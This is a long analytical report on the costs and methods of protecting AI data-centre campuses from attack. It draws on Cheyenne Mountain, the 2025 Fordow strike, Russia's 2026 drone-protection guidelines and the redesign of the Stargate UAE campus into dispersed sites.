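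The mountain's springs produce more water than the base uses. One reservoir holds 5,700 cubic metres for general needs and another holds 17,000 to absorb waste heat, according to Wikipedia's *Cheyenne Mountain Complex*. Together they hold six million US gallons, which matches the Center for Land Use Interpretation's figure. The base also stores about a month's supplies.

The Cheyenne Mountain complex cost $142.4 million to build. American consumer prices have risen ten- or elevenfold since the mid-1960s, so that is about $1.5 billion in 2026 dollars. Building it today would probably cost more, because construction prices have risen faster than consumer prices.

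Route Fifty's *Computers, bodies warm up DOD's cold mountain* (1998) reports a much higher estimate by the General Accounting Office, the auditor for the US Congress, of $18 billion in 1998 dollars for the same construction job. The original cost, adjusted for inflation to 1998, would be only about $750 million. The auditors may have included warning computers and communications that the original figure left out, or the article may have misreported their estimate. The inflation-adjusted figure is the better guide to the cost of the bunker itself.

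Cheyenne Mountain cost $1.5 billion for 10.5 MW, or about $145 million per megawatt. A typical AI campus costs about $14 million per megawatt, excluding the computing hardware. Cheyenne's figure is higher partly because its builders needed room for hundreds of people and had no reason to fit as much computing as possible into the space, so it can't be scaled up to estimate the price of a hardened gigawatt campus.

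NORAD moved its daily operations from the mountain to a headquarters at nearby Peterson Space Force Base, and since 2008 it has kept the mountain complex as an alternate command centre and training site. A military command can keep a second control room mostly in reserve, but an AI company could hardly afford to do that with a $44 billion campus.

### One day without outside air

A superhard site has to hold all its waste heat inside until it can reopen. In one day, a gigawatt campus produces:

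1,000,000,000 watts × 86,400 seconds = 86.4 trillion joules

Each kilogram of water absorbs about 4,186 joules for every degree it warms. If the water can warm by 10 °C, the campus needs:

86.4 trillion ÷ (4,186 × 10) = 2.06 billion kilograms

That is about 2.1 million cubic metres, or more than 800 Olympic swimming pools. The Army manual's rule of thumb gives a similar figure, 2.15 million cubic metres. Cheyenne Mountain's heat-sink reservoir would last a gigawatt campus about 12 minutes.

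Designers can store the same heat in less space by letting the water get hotter or by starting with ice.

| How to absorb 1 GW of heat for a day | Volume needed |
|---|---|
| Water, warmed by 10 °C | 2.1 million m³ |
| Water, warmed from 5 °C to 45 °C | 520,000 m³ |
| Ice, melted and warmed to 45 °C | 180,000 m³ |
| Water, boiled off as steam | About 37,000 m³ |

The second and third methods suit the newest AI chips, which can accept coolant at 45 °C. The Army manual recommended liquid cooling for electronics as early as 1983, partly because the stored water can then get warmer and still cool the equipment. Real reservoirs would need to be somewhat larger than these, because warm water returning from the machines mixes with the cold. The manual allows about 10 per cent for such losses. In peacetime, coolers on the surface would keep the reservoir cold.

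Boiling takes much less water, but the steam has to go outside, so the site is no longer completely sealed. Coolant leaves even the newest chips at about 55 °C, too cool to boil water at normal pressure, so the method works better for heat from hot engines.

A sealed site also needs a power source that doesn't use outside air. According to the manual, batteries were the only practical choice in 1983. At the $200 per kilowatt-hour assumed earlier, enough batteries to supply a gigawatt for a day would cost $4.8 billion. They would fill about 4,800 standard 20-foot containers, at about 5 MWh each, and so take up much less room than the warm water.

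Engineers have also experimented with diesel engines that take in their own exhaust, enriched with stored oxygen. At the manual's rates, generating a gigawatt this way would use about 35,000 tonnes of oxygen a day. The test engine turned only about 20 per cent of its fuel energy into electricity, and in a sealed site all the fuel energy ends up as heat. Cooling the site would therefore take five times as much water as the electrical load alone would, or about 10 million cubic metres for a single day at a 10 °C rise.

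Cheyenne Mountain stores a month of supplies. To run at full power for that long, a sealed gigawatt campus would need 62 million cubic metres of water and $144 billion of batteries, more than three times the cost of the campus itself. The manual notes that sealed power and heat systems can determine the cost of an entire facility, and for an AI campus they would.

But an AI company may not need to operate through an attack, as a command centre must, because a training run can stop and resume from a checkpoint. Chips that are switched off produce no heat. If the campus shut down its computers and used one megawatt for drainage pumps, lighting, air treatment and monitoring, it would need only 62,000 cubic metres of water and $144 million of batteries to last a month. Drainage would matter because ground shock can open cracks in the rock and let in more groundwater.

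A government that relied on AI to fight a war might not accept a full shutdown, and could instead harden a small part of the campus and let the rest stop. A 10 MW hall would need 21,000 cubic metres of water to absorb its heat for a day, not much more than Cheyenne Mountain's heat sink holds. The hall would have about 70 of today's densest working racks, enough to run trained models for a limited number of users but not to continue a training run that had filled the campus.

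The operator would also have to decide when to start using the stored energy. The manual raises the question of when a "mysterious" loss of grid power counts as an attack. Treating every blackout as an attack will use up batteries and reservoir space that may be needed later, but waiting too long could leave the air ducts open when the first weapon arrives.

### What the strike on Fordow showed

Iran began work on the Fordow plant in 2006. It lies under about 90 metres of rock and held centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or, at higher concentrations, weapons. When Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, it had no weapon that could reach that deep, according to CSIS's *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program*. The United States had one, and Fox News' *Inside Operation Midnight Hammer* reports that on 22 June US bombers dropped twelve 30,000-pound bombs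 on Fordow and two on another underground plant at Natanz.

Fordow's depth meant that attacking it took long preparation and many aircraft. American analysts began studying how to attack it soon after construction started, and the operation drew on about 15 years of work, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘15 Years of Incredible Work’*. Some 125 aircraft took part, and Israel had already destroyed many of Iran's air defences. Shortly before the strike, Iran tried to protect the plant's ventilation shafts with concrete. This forced the Americans to change their plan but did not stop them, according to *B-2 pilots reveal how Israeli strikes cleared path for US attack* (Weiss, 2026).

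Officials and experts disagreed about the damage from the start. The White House's *Iran’s Nuclear Facilities Have Been Obliterated* (2025) collected statements from American and Israeli officials three days after the strike, including one from Israel's atomic energy commission that the attack had made Fordow inoperable. Press reports had said that a leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency suggested the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. Independent experts who studied satellite images thought the plant was severely damaged and possibly destroyed, according to ThePrint's *Post-US strike satellite images show ‘severe damage’ to Fordow, but experts disagree*. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, said that nobody could yet fully assess the damage underground, as quoted in The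 Media Line's *IAEA Says Iran’s Fordo Site Likely Suffered Major Damage*.

Some of these statements are about different things. A bomb can put a plant out of action without bringing down its ceiling, and a country can lose a plant but keep the uranium and knowledge it needs to build another. The estimate of a few months was about the whole programme, so it does not contradict the Israeli statement about Fordow. No one could have established from the air within three days that "obliterated" was accurate.

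Later evidence supports severe damage at Fordow, but its extent remains uncertain. In November 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* judged that the attack had largely destroyed the site. The Institute could see only damage checks and minimal clean-up there. Early in 2026 the IAEA noticed activity at the site but could not determine its purpose, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. In June the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that Iran had still not confirmed the plant's condition.

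As of 13 November 2026, inspectors had not returned to any of the nuclear sites bombed in June 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). That month David Albright, head of the Institute for Science and International Security, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Iran's centrifuge programme "as it was, no longer exists". Fordow is therefore very probably out of use as an enrichment plant, but no public evidence from inside shows how much of the cavern is still standing.

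An attack on a buried site can wreck the equipment without collapsing the hall. Centrifuges spin so fast that strong vibration or a sudden power cut can destroy them. Servers are sturdier, but a shock could still break coolant pipes and shake components loose unless the racks were mounted on springs. Anyone planning to bury servers therefore needs to know whether the chips would survive, as well as whether the ceiling would hold.

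### Depth, entrances and bigger bombs

The US National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) concluded that many of the more important deeply buried targets were beyond the reach of conventional penetrating bombs and that only nuclear weapons could threaten them. A press release about the study, *Many Deaths Still Expected With Earth-Penetrating Nuclear Weapons* (2005), gives 250 metres as the typical depth of most underground facilities. Fordow is much shallower than that, so the 2025 strike does not refute the study's conclusion.

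A nuclear weapon that explodes in the ground needs much less power to destroy a deep bunker than one that explodes on the surface. But it cannot go deep enough to contain the explosion, and the committee estimated that it could kill a million people or more in a heavily populated area. To attack a sufficiently deep site, an attacker must therefore either use nuclear weapons or try to cut the site off from the surface.

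Iran's tunnels at Isfahan show how the second option can work. American strikes destroyed tunnel entrances and ventilation systems there, and Iran had restored limited access to at least one entrance by September 2025, according to an assessment reported by Iran International. In March 2026 Grossi said the IAEA believed a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in the tunnels. The uranium may well have survived, because in storage it needs no electricity, cooling or outside connection. Chips behind a blocked entrance might survive too, but they would be useless until the owner restored all three.

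An attacker can also strike the same site again. In satellite images from March 2026, nine months after the first bombing, the IAEA saw new damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz. More entrances and separate supply routes make a site harder to isolate, but each one is also something to defend.

Bombs may improve during the life of an underground campus, and its owner cannot easily make the caverns deeper. In September 2026, Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* reported that a Pentagon agency was hurrying to test weapons that might go deeper than those used on Fordow.

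Even so, 90 metres of rock could be very effective against a less capable enemy. Iran, for example, has no publicly known bomb comparable to the ones that hit Fordow, and no heavy bomber to carry one.

### The price of a square foot

Larry Hall, the Kansas bunker seller, told Jones that a new data centre in a nuclear-hardened bunker costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as a new one above ground. The cheapest project Hall's company had priced was an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker for $45 million. Cheyenne Mountain is the obvious government comparison.

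| Space | Price per square foot |
|---|---|
| New data centre above ground (from Hall's comparison) | About $1,000 |
| Existing bunker priced by Hall's company | About $830 |
| New underground data centre (Hall) | More than $2,000 |
| Cheyenne Mountain, in 2026 dollars | Nearly $7,000 |

The Cheyenne figure is the $1.5 billion divided by the 5.1 acres inside the mountain. The buildings there have two or three storeys, so a square foot of usable floor may have cost less. Hall gives no overpressure rating, so "nuclear-hardened" could mean anything from the Army manual's lowest grade upwards. The existing bunker covers about 5,000 square metres, less than a football pitch, and was cheap partly because the excavation had already been done.

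Hall also told Jones that an underground concrete shelter the size of a Manhattan block might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers. At $2,000 per square foot, $200 million would buy only 100,000 square feet, about half a typical block. These are a salesman's round numbers for projects much smaller than an AI campus, so a reliable estimate would still require a builder's quotation.

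Hall's and Cheyenne Mountain's prices suggest that floor space is not the main expense. At five square metres per rack, including aisles and pipes, the 7,000 or so dense racks of a gigawatt campus would need 35,000 square metres (about 377,000 square feet) of halls. That much space would cost about $750 million at Hall's price and $2.5 billion at Cheyenne Mountain's, compared with $30 billion for the chips inside.

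A company that wanted to run the halls at full power for one day while the site was sealed would spend another $4.8 billion on batteries, plus the cost of digging the reservoir. Delay could cost more than either. A hardened campus that took as long to open as Cheyenne Mountain would open at least a year later than the slowest of the gigawatt campuses that Epoch AI tracked, and each year of delay would cost its owner $4 billion to $13 billion.

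## Russia's 2026 protection guidelines and what each level costs

The Russian government and the industry began working out the price of protection after drones had started hitting data centres. On 25 October 2026, two and a half weeks after the first strike on Yandex, Kommersant reported that a digital ministry task force had approved recommendations for protecting data centres from drones and other airborne threats, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*. They apply to planned, half-built and working sites, whoever owns them.

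### Three classes of site

The recommendations sort critical data centres by how much disruption an attack would cause. The definitions in this table come from Kommersant and the building types from iXBT.

| Class | What a successful attack could cause | Type of building |
|---|---|---|
| K1, strategic | Loss of key state functions for an hour or more | Preferably underground or in a bunker |
| K2, regional or industry-wide | Failure of economically or socially important systems for four hours or more | Solid surface building |
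| K3, corporate | Serious losses for single organisations, without wide consequences for the state | Ordinary surface building |

The classes measure disruption to the state and the economy, not the price of the equipment. A campus that only trained AI models could therefore be classed as K3 and housed in an ordinary building, even with billions of dollars of chips inside, because no public service would stop if it burned down. A small hall that ran a national payments register might be K1. That makes sense for a government, but the classes are the wrong measure for an AI company deciding how much to spend.

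Owners of existing sites are supposed to make them harder to see from the air, strengthen their structures, and add radio jamming and systems that stop drones. Camouflage has limited value because, as Kommersant points out, the locations of large Russian data centres are already public. The ministry also plans a single situation centre through which operators can deal with the armed forces and emergency services.

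According to CNews, the structures should protect the cooling and power equipment as well as the data halls from blast and fragments. This is the most useful part of the document and the hardest to carry out. A concrete roof over the coolers would block the air they need, so an owner can realistically only put walls around them and mesh above, but mesh does not stop a blast wave.

### What operators must do and what they may ignore

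The ministry calls the document recommendations, although CNews's headline calls it requirements, and none of the reports mentions a deadline or a fine. The pressure on companies comes from Decree 604, which President Putin signed on 24 August. It lets the government take temporary control of a company's property if it judges that the company has protected an important facility badly, including against drones. The state's manager can do anything an owner can except dispose of the property, and the decree sets no time limit, according to The Insider's *Putin authorizes the seizure of corporate assets*.

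The decree covers communications facilities, and its list of them is open-ended. CNews reports that the decree applies to data centres. Operators are free to ignore the recommendations, but after a strike officials would probably use them to judge whether the operator had done enough.

The one firm obligation on owners of commercial data centres is to reserve 10% of their capacity, as Putin ordered on 2 November. They had ten days to set it aside and must hand it over within a day if the government asks. They can count the 10% across all their sites. State bodies are exempt, and so are corporate data centres that serve only their owners. CNews, citing a Vedomosti report based on three unnamed sources, said that operators with no free space would have to disconnect customers and that the ministry warned it might use Decree 604 against those who refused.

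It is unclear how much this will cost operators. Oleg Izumrudov, who heads a consortium of Russian storage-system developers, told Kommersant that about 30% of commercial data-centre capacity is already kept idle as a reserve. That is hard to reconcile with reports that cloud companies had 90% of their capacity in use, unless his figure covers floor space and power and theirs covers working servers. An operator that kept a tenth of its capacity empty would have to build 11% more to sell the same amount, which would cost as much as nets and shelters are supposed to.

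### "Dig in", says the minister

On 12 November the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told an industry forum that data centres clearly needed to "dig in" and that the ministry was already recommending it, according to the business news agency Prime. He preferred burying them to moving them abroad. Life.ru noted that he announced no requirement to move underground and no dates.

Ten days earlier, Vedomosti had quoted an unnamed senior manager at Rostelecom, the state telecoms company, who said the company was working on underground data centres and negotiating with the mining company Nornickel. But on 1 December Rostelecom's president, Mikhail Oseevsky, said it was not building any. According to Vedomosti, he called the job very complex engineering, and said that he did not know of anyone who intended to do it and that everyone was trying to use existing structures. The two statements may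 be compatible, because a mining company has tunnels and the negotiations could be about fitting out an old one.

Nornickel also has its own power stations and gas fields, with capacity to spare. But Anton Salov, who directs an association of cloud providers, told Kommersant that the region around the company's mines in the far north has no long-distance fibre, that few specialists would go there to look after servers, and that keeping spare parts in stock would be expensive.

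Ilya Seredyuk, who succeeded Sergei Tsivilev as governor of the Kemerovo coal region, instead suggested using worked-out open-cast mines about 300 metres deep. The rock walls would shield a data centre at the bottom from the sides, and groundwater could help cool it. But an open pit has no roof, so it offers little protection against attacks from above.

### The cost ladder

There are three published estimates of what protection adds to the price, and each uses a different base.

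| Level of protection | Extra cost | Base | Does the base include servers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections | 5–10% | Cost of the site | Not stated |
| Underground building | 30–40% | 1.2–1.3 billion roubles per MW of IT load | Not stated; too low to include AI chips |
| Nuclear-hardened space | About 100% | About $1,000 per square foot above ground | Too low to include AI chips |

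The lowest estimate, 5 to 10 per cent, comes from Roman Chustuzian of the investment firm Kama Flow, who also supplied the repair times for Yandex's sites. According to the news site SIA, he said that even if such measures added that much, it would not compare with losing 87% of a site's value and months of work. He was arguing for buying protection, and the figure is not based on a builder's estimate. Other people in the industry told Kommersant that full protection for a large data centre would cost at least hundreds of millions of roubles. The two estimates roughly agree, since 5 to 10 per cent of the cost of a 20 MW site, which is 12 billion roubles without servers, is 600 million to 1.2 billion.

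Several outlets also report that customers' monthly bills will rise by up to 10%, which is a separate forecast despite the similar number.

The figures for underground building come from the market researcher iKS-Consulting, whose consultant Denis Patrikeev gave the premium to CNews. The magazine Expert adds that the premium is for a site of equal capacity and reliability. At 80.54 roubles to the dollar, the rate Moskovskaya Perspektiva printed in late October, the base cost is $15 million to $16 million per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates that an AI campus costs $14 million per megawatt without the computing hardware, which would add another $30 million. The Russian base cost therefore cannot include AI chips.

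The iKS base might include ordinary servers. Chustuzian prices a building and its plant at only 0.6 billion roubles per megawatt and says the servers cost more than that, so the total is at least 1.2 billion. ServerNews reports that Rostelecom's president put the price with servers at about 1 billion per megawatt. But a property consultant quoted in ServerNews' *NK Group построит кампус из 11 ЦОД в Домодедово* expected 600 to 800 million for a campus near Moscow. If the iKS base does include servers, the extra 30 to 40 per cent is roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the price of the building and plant.

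According to figures from the property firm NF Group in ServerNews, general building work makes up only about 15% of the construction cost of a Russian data centre, and power, cooling and other engineering systems make up 75%. If the engineering cost the same underground, the building work would have to cost at least three times as much to produce the 30 to 40% premium. In practice, some of the increase would go on mine ventilation, gas detection, hoists, waterproofing and escape routes, and cheaper cooling might offset part of it. Kommersant's interviewees also put the premium at 40%, but they thought most of it would be running costs. If they are right, a budget that covers only construction will leave out most of the premium.

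Nobody seems to have checked these figures against a finished building. Lefdal's low building costs are a poor guide, because miners had already dug its caverns. MeGa Plast, a company in Omsk, has designed what CNews calls Russia's first underground data centre, with 4,200 AI racks and 100 MW of recoverable heat. It puts the total cost at 15.58 billion roubles, including a 160-metre office tower on top. That is a tenth of what the iKS figures imply for a 100 MW site without a tower, and it isn't credible. The company is still looking for backers.

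The doubling for nuclear-hardened space is the bunker seller Larry Hall's figure.

Russian analysts expect few customers for this protection. Artem Semenikhin, an independent expert quoted by CNews, forecasts that underground sites could meet 1 to 3 per cent of Russian demand by 2031, with 5 to 10 sites of 5 to 10 MW each, or 25 to 100 MW in total. Even the upper figure is less than the IT power of one of the eight buildings at Abilene.

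### Burying a gigawatt for an extra 13 per cent

Hall's prices imply that a nuclear-hardened data centre costs about $1,000 more per square foot than an ordinary one. Suppose a gigawatt campus has 4 million square feet of floor and costs $30 billion, chips included:

4,000,000 × $1,000 = $4 billion

$4 billion ÷ $30 billion = 13%

Both inputs are assumptions, and changing either would change the result. At Epoch AI's price of $44 billion for a gigawatt, the extra cost is 9% of the campus total. If the owner hardened only the roughly 377,000 square feet that the racks need, the extra cost would be about $380 million, less than 1% of the total. The Russian premium leads to a similar estimate for the whole site. Adding 30 to 40% to the $14 billion that Epoch AI allows for everything but computing would cost $4.2 billion to $5.6 billion, or 10 to 13% of the total.

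A premium that doubles the price of the building therefore adds only about a tenth to the price of the campus, because the chips cost the same wherever they are. Companies that spend $44 billion on a site could afford this. But the premium doesn't include a year's delay, which would cost another $4 billion to $13 billion, and burial doesn't protect the coolers that stay on the surface. If nobody attacks, the owner gets only better protection from burglars and storms. The main obstacle for a large new Russian site is still getting enough electricity in the right place, according to Konstantin Stepanov, who runs development for Rostelecom's data-centre business.

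### The strike risk at which protection pays

Protection pays for itself if it costs less than the losses it prevents. Ignoring interest, the break-even point is:

yearly strike risk = premium ÷ (years of use × share of value lost in a strike × share of losses prevented)

Take the middle of Chustuzian's range, a premium of 7.5%, and the 87% loss. Assume that the measures prevent half of such losses and that the equipment lasts five years:

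0.075 ÷ (5 × 0.87 × 0.5) = 0.034

The protection saves the owner money if the risk of a strike is more than about 3.4% a year, or one strike every 29 years. This assumes that the owner rebuilds after each strike. If the first strike ends the project, the threshold is about 3.7%.

Three of these inputs are weak. Chustuzian does not explain the 87% in the published remark, and neither does Cybernews' *Russia desperate to camouflage its data centers*, which repeats it. The figure seems to describe near-total destruction. Yandex probably lost less, since its supercomputers seem to have survived. With a loss of 40%, the threshold rises to 7.5%.

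The premium and the loss must also be shares of the same total. If nets and shelters cost 7.5% of the building and plant but also protect the chips, they cost about $1 billion at a $44 billion campus, or 2.4% of its value, and the threshold drops to 1.1%. This may be the better calculation for AI campuses, because more expensive racks don't make the nets more expensive.

### How much nets can stop

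The assumption that protection prevents half the losses is the weakest of the three, because the true share depends on the weapon and no one has published a measurement. A net or metal grille is meant to catch a drone, or set off its charge, before it reaches the wall. That turns a direct hit into an explosion a few metres away, which a solid wall may survive. The distance needed grows with the cube root of the charge, so eight times as much explosive produces the same blast pressure twice as far away. A frame built for light drones is therefore too close to the wall to protect it from a heavier warhead, and a ballistic missile would pass through it.

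The Russian oil industry has longer experience with such defences. The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* reports that a leaked document from the oil company Rosneft acknowledged that many of them could not guarantee safety from explosions or debris. Anton Averyanov, who runs the IT group ST IT, told Kommersant that a thin covering of soil would probably stop light drones but that heavier charges could break through.

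Denis Kuskov, head of the research agency TelecomDaily, said in НСН's *IT-эксперт рассказал о сложности защиты ЦОДов в больших городах* that an isolated building in a field is fairly easy to screen, while one in a city centre is not. He also said that some data centres already had protection when drones hit Yandex. How well that protection worked would be the best available test of the 50% assumption, but operators keep such details secret.

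### Texas and a war zone

The same formula gives the most an owner should pay, as a share of the site's value, at a given risk. Every row in this table assumes five years of use and an 87% loss.

| Site | Assumed strike risk per year | Losses prevented | Highest premium worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.1% | Half | 0.2% |
| Average Russian data centre | 3.3% | Half | 7% |
| War zone, light drones | 20% | Half | 44% |
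| War zone, heavier weapons | 20% | A tenth | 9% |

The Texas risk is a guess, and probably high for an air attack. Even so, the full 7.5% package would cost 34 times what it saved. On a $44 billion campus, 0.2% is still about $96 million, enough for a lot of fencing, sensors and spare fibre. Some of that is worth having anyway, because a second fibre route also helps when a digger cuts the first.

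The Russian figure treats October's six strikes as a whole year's total and divides them by the 181 data centres that Russia had in February, according to The Record. The result is almost exactly the break-even point. Kommersant's interviewee counted about 250 data centres, which would lower the risk to 2.4%, while further strikes would raise it. The risk also varied widely between sites. Ukraine chose large sites owned by well-known companies and the state, so they faced a much higher risk than a small hosting firm did. About three-quarters of Russia's commercial capacity is in the Moscow region, but none of the six sites was there, perhaps because Moscow has stronger air defences.

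A 20% annual risk is not extreme for a war zone. In September alone, Russia damaged about ten data centres in Kyiv, which has 27 commercial ones. At that level of risk, nets and shelters are worth buying even if they fail nine times out of ten, because they cost little compared with the losses they occasionally prevent.

By the same test, burial pays for itself above a strike risk of 3.7% a year if it adds $4.9 billion to a $44 billion campus and prevents 70% of the losses, with the coolers still exposed. Adding a year's delay raises the threshold to between 7% and 13%. The threshold would fall if the cavern outlasted several generations of chips, or if the calculation included the revenue an attack would interrupt. None of these adjustments comes close to justifying burial in Texas. At a risk of 20% a year, or about one strike every five years, burial pays for itself even with the most expensive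 delay, though the owner could also build somewhere else.

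## The Stargate UAE campus: dispersal and air defence

The United Arab Emirates is building an AI campus near Abu Dhabi that would eventually have at least four times the power capacity of the Abilene campus. The site is within range of the types of Iranian drones and missiles that hit Amazon's data centres in March. The UAE announced the project before the war, so it now has to decide how much of the campus to protect, bury or move.

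### Five gigawatts on ten square miles

The original plan put 5 GW of data centres on a single desert site of ten square miles (26 square kilometres), according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the AI company that leads the project. In return for advanced American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate data centres in the United States.

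The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to Converge Digest. Reuters puts its cost at $30 billion, but Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, gives almost the same figure for all 5 GW. Reuters' version is more plausible, because the whole campus would cost about $220 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt. Even for 1 GW, $30 billion is low and may exclude some equipment.

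According to calculations in The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), at full load the first gigawatt would use nearly three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do now, and the full campus would add about a quarter to national consumption. To help meet the demand, state-backed companies are building a 1 GW gas-fired power station for data centres and a solar plant with enough batteries to supply another gigawatt around the clock.

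In October 2025 G42 expected to finish the full gigawatt in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). By December more than 5,000 people were working on the first 200 MW, which was due in the third quarter of 2026 (The National, 2025).

### Iran's threat and the revised plan

On 3 April 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video showing a satellite image of what they said was the Stargate site. A military spokesman threatened the "complete and utter annihilation" of regional energy and technology companies with American shareholders if the United States attacked Iranian power plants, according to International Business Times UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi*.

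Emirati officials had begun to review their plans soon after the first Iranian attacks. On 11 September Reuters reported that they were likely to replace the single campus with a network of data centres around the country. The first phase would stay where it is, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Officials were considering putting some of the other buildings underground, and possibly those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The redesign also includes interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

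Reuters relied on six anonymous sources. Four described the network of sites, three the air defences and one the concrete. Reuters could not find out how close the government was to a final decision, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule.

G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project for security and resilience. This doesn't contradict the report, since builders can carry on with the first phase while officials redesign the other 4 GW. The UAE's ambassador to Washington had similarly promised in May to "harden what needs hardening", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

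The first 200 MW is somewhat behind its third-quarter date. In August Khazna, the G42 company in charge of construction, said the war had caused no delays and that it would hand over capacity to customers by the end of the year (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). Officials have also described the first phase as 500 MW, without explaining the difference (Zawya, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). On 26 November The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) still called the 5 GW campus "planned".

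The later phases also depend on US policy. In November President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad, and the Commerce Department tightened its controls on chips for such sites. The UAE can import advanced American chips without individual licences only until about April 2027.

Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, repeated the country's threat in a CNN interview reported on 30 November. He said that Iran could attack American-linked data centres in the region if the United States resumed its strikes, and that this could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook (2026), *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). The economic forecast is far-fetched, since about half the world's data-centre market will be in the United States by 2030 (Stephen N R, *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare*).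 But Iran has already shown that it can hit data centres in the UAE.

### One site or ten

The UAE has not said how many sites it wants. Ten sites of 500 MW make a convenient comparison with the original plan.

Suppose the 5 GW consists of 50 buildings of 100 MW, the size of the first two at Stargate UAE. An attacker targeting buildings one by one would have to disable 25 to remove half the capacity, whether the buildings stood together or in ten groups of five. Dispersal helps because buildings on the same site share power, fibre and other supplies. Losing those supplies could stop all 50 buildings on a single campus, but only five if it happened at one of ten separate sites.

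The table assumes that the attacker attacks every site, and that each attack either stops the site completely or fails, independently of the others.

| Chance that an attack stops a site | Chance of losing at least half of 5 GW: one site | The same with ten sites | Average loss in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.5 GW |
| 20% | 20% | 3% | 1 GW |
| 30% | 30% | 15% | 1.5 GW |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | 2.5 GW |

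Dispersal leaves the average loss unchanged but makes a disastrous loss much rarer, as long as each site is fairly hard to hit. Smaller losses become more common. If the attack on each site has a 10% chance of success, the owner of ten sites has a 65% chance of losing at least one. If the defences are so poor that half the attacks succeed, dispersal makes the owner slightly more likely to lose at least half the capacity.

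Attacks on different sites may also not be independent. Ten sites on the same national grid can lose power together, and an attacker can return night after night, as Russia did in Kyiv. Dispersal would also leave fewer interceptors at each site. The UAE could use a stock of 200 to defend a single campus, but if it divided them equally among ten sites, each would have only 20, and an attack by 40 drones would use up the supply at any one of them. Long-range batteries that cover several sites would reduce this problem, but the sites would have to be closer together and therefore less dispersed.

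Dispersal might protect the campus from attacks aimed at other targets nearby. According to Reuters, the present site is near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran attacked during the war. In Bahrain, a drone strike near an Amazon data centre put the facility out of service.

The main cost of these benefits is buying duplicate equipment. The table compares the two layouts, assuming that each has square sites and a total of 26 square kilometres of usable land.

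| What the owner needs | One 5 GW site | Ten 500 MW sites | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 37 km² | 68 km² | A safety strip 500 metres wide around each site |
| Fence to guard | 20 km | 64 km | Fence around the usable land |
| Capacity of power lines | 6 GW | 10 GW | Each site can lose one line; lines carry 1 GW to the large site and 500 MW to the small ones |
| Spare power and cooling plant | 100 MW | 1,000 MW | One spare 100 MW block per site |

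Desert land is cheap, so the extra area adds little to the cost. The spare plant adds more. At an assumed $10 billion per gigawatt for power and cooling equipment, the additional 900 MW would cost $9 billion, or about 4% of the estimated $220 billion for the whole campus. The lines, guards and technicians would add to that. The total is still modest compared with the cost of the chips, and some of the spare plant would also be useful in ordinary breakdowns.

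### Training one model at several sites

According to The National's article on the UAE's power supply, large training runs work best when the chips are close together, and splitting them across sites can reduce performance. The size of the reduction depends on which part of the work the sites share.

Chips that split a single layer of a model between them have to exchange results many times during each training step. If a step needed 10,000 exchanges one after another, and a distance of 200 kilometres added two milliseconds to each, the step would take 20 seconds longer. These chips therefore have to be on one site, and preferably in one building.

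Splitting the training data between sites is much easier. Each site keeps complete copies of the model and trains them on its own share of the data. At the end of each step, the sites combine the changes they have calculated, so that all the copies match again. A 500 MW site is easily large enough for this, because it would have hundreds of thousands of chips, and a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) fits on fewer than a hundred of the newest ones.

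The bandwidth this takes is fairly easy to estimate. At two bytes per parameter, the changes to a trillion-parameter model amount to 2 terabytes. In a common method of combining them, each of n sites sends:

2 × (n − 1) ÷ n × 2 terabytes

With ten sites, each site sends 3.6 terabytes per step. To send it in ten seconds, a site needs a connection of 2.9 terabits a second, which one pair of fibres can easily carry. The UAE is a few hundred kilometres across, so distance adds a couple of milliseconds to each exchange, which is negligible if the sites exchange data once every ten seconds.

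DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, needs much less bandwidth because each site trains alone for many steps before it shares its changes. If the ten sites shared changes every 100 steps and spread each transfer over the whole interval, each would need about 29 gigabits a second. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard et al., 2025) describes a version that also sends the model in pieces, compresses the data and lets training continue during the transfer. On models with up to a few billion parameters, it reached similar quality to ordinary training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

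Those models were hundreds of times smaller than the largest ones, and copies that train separately for longer can diverge and learn less from the same data. But sites within the UAE could avoid most of that risk, because ordinary fibre can handle an exchange at every step. The method is more useful between continents or where fibre is scarce.

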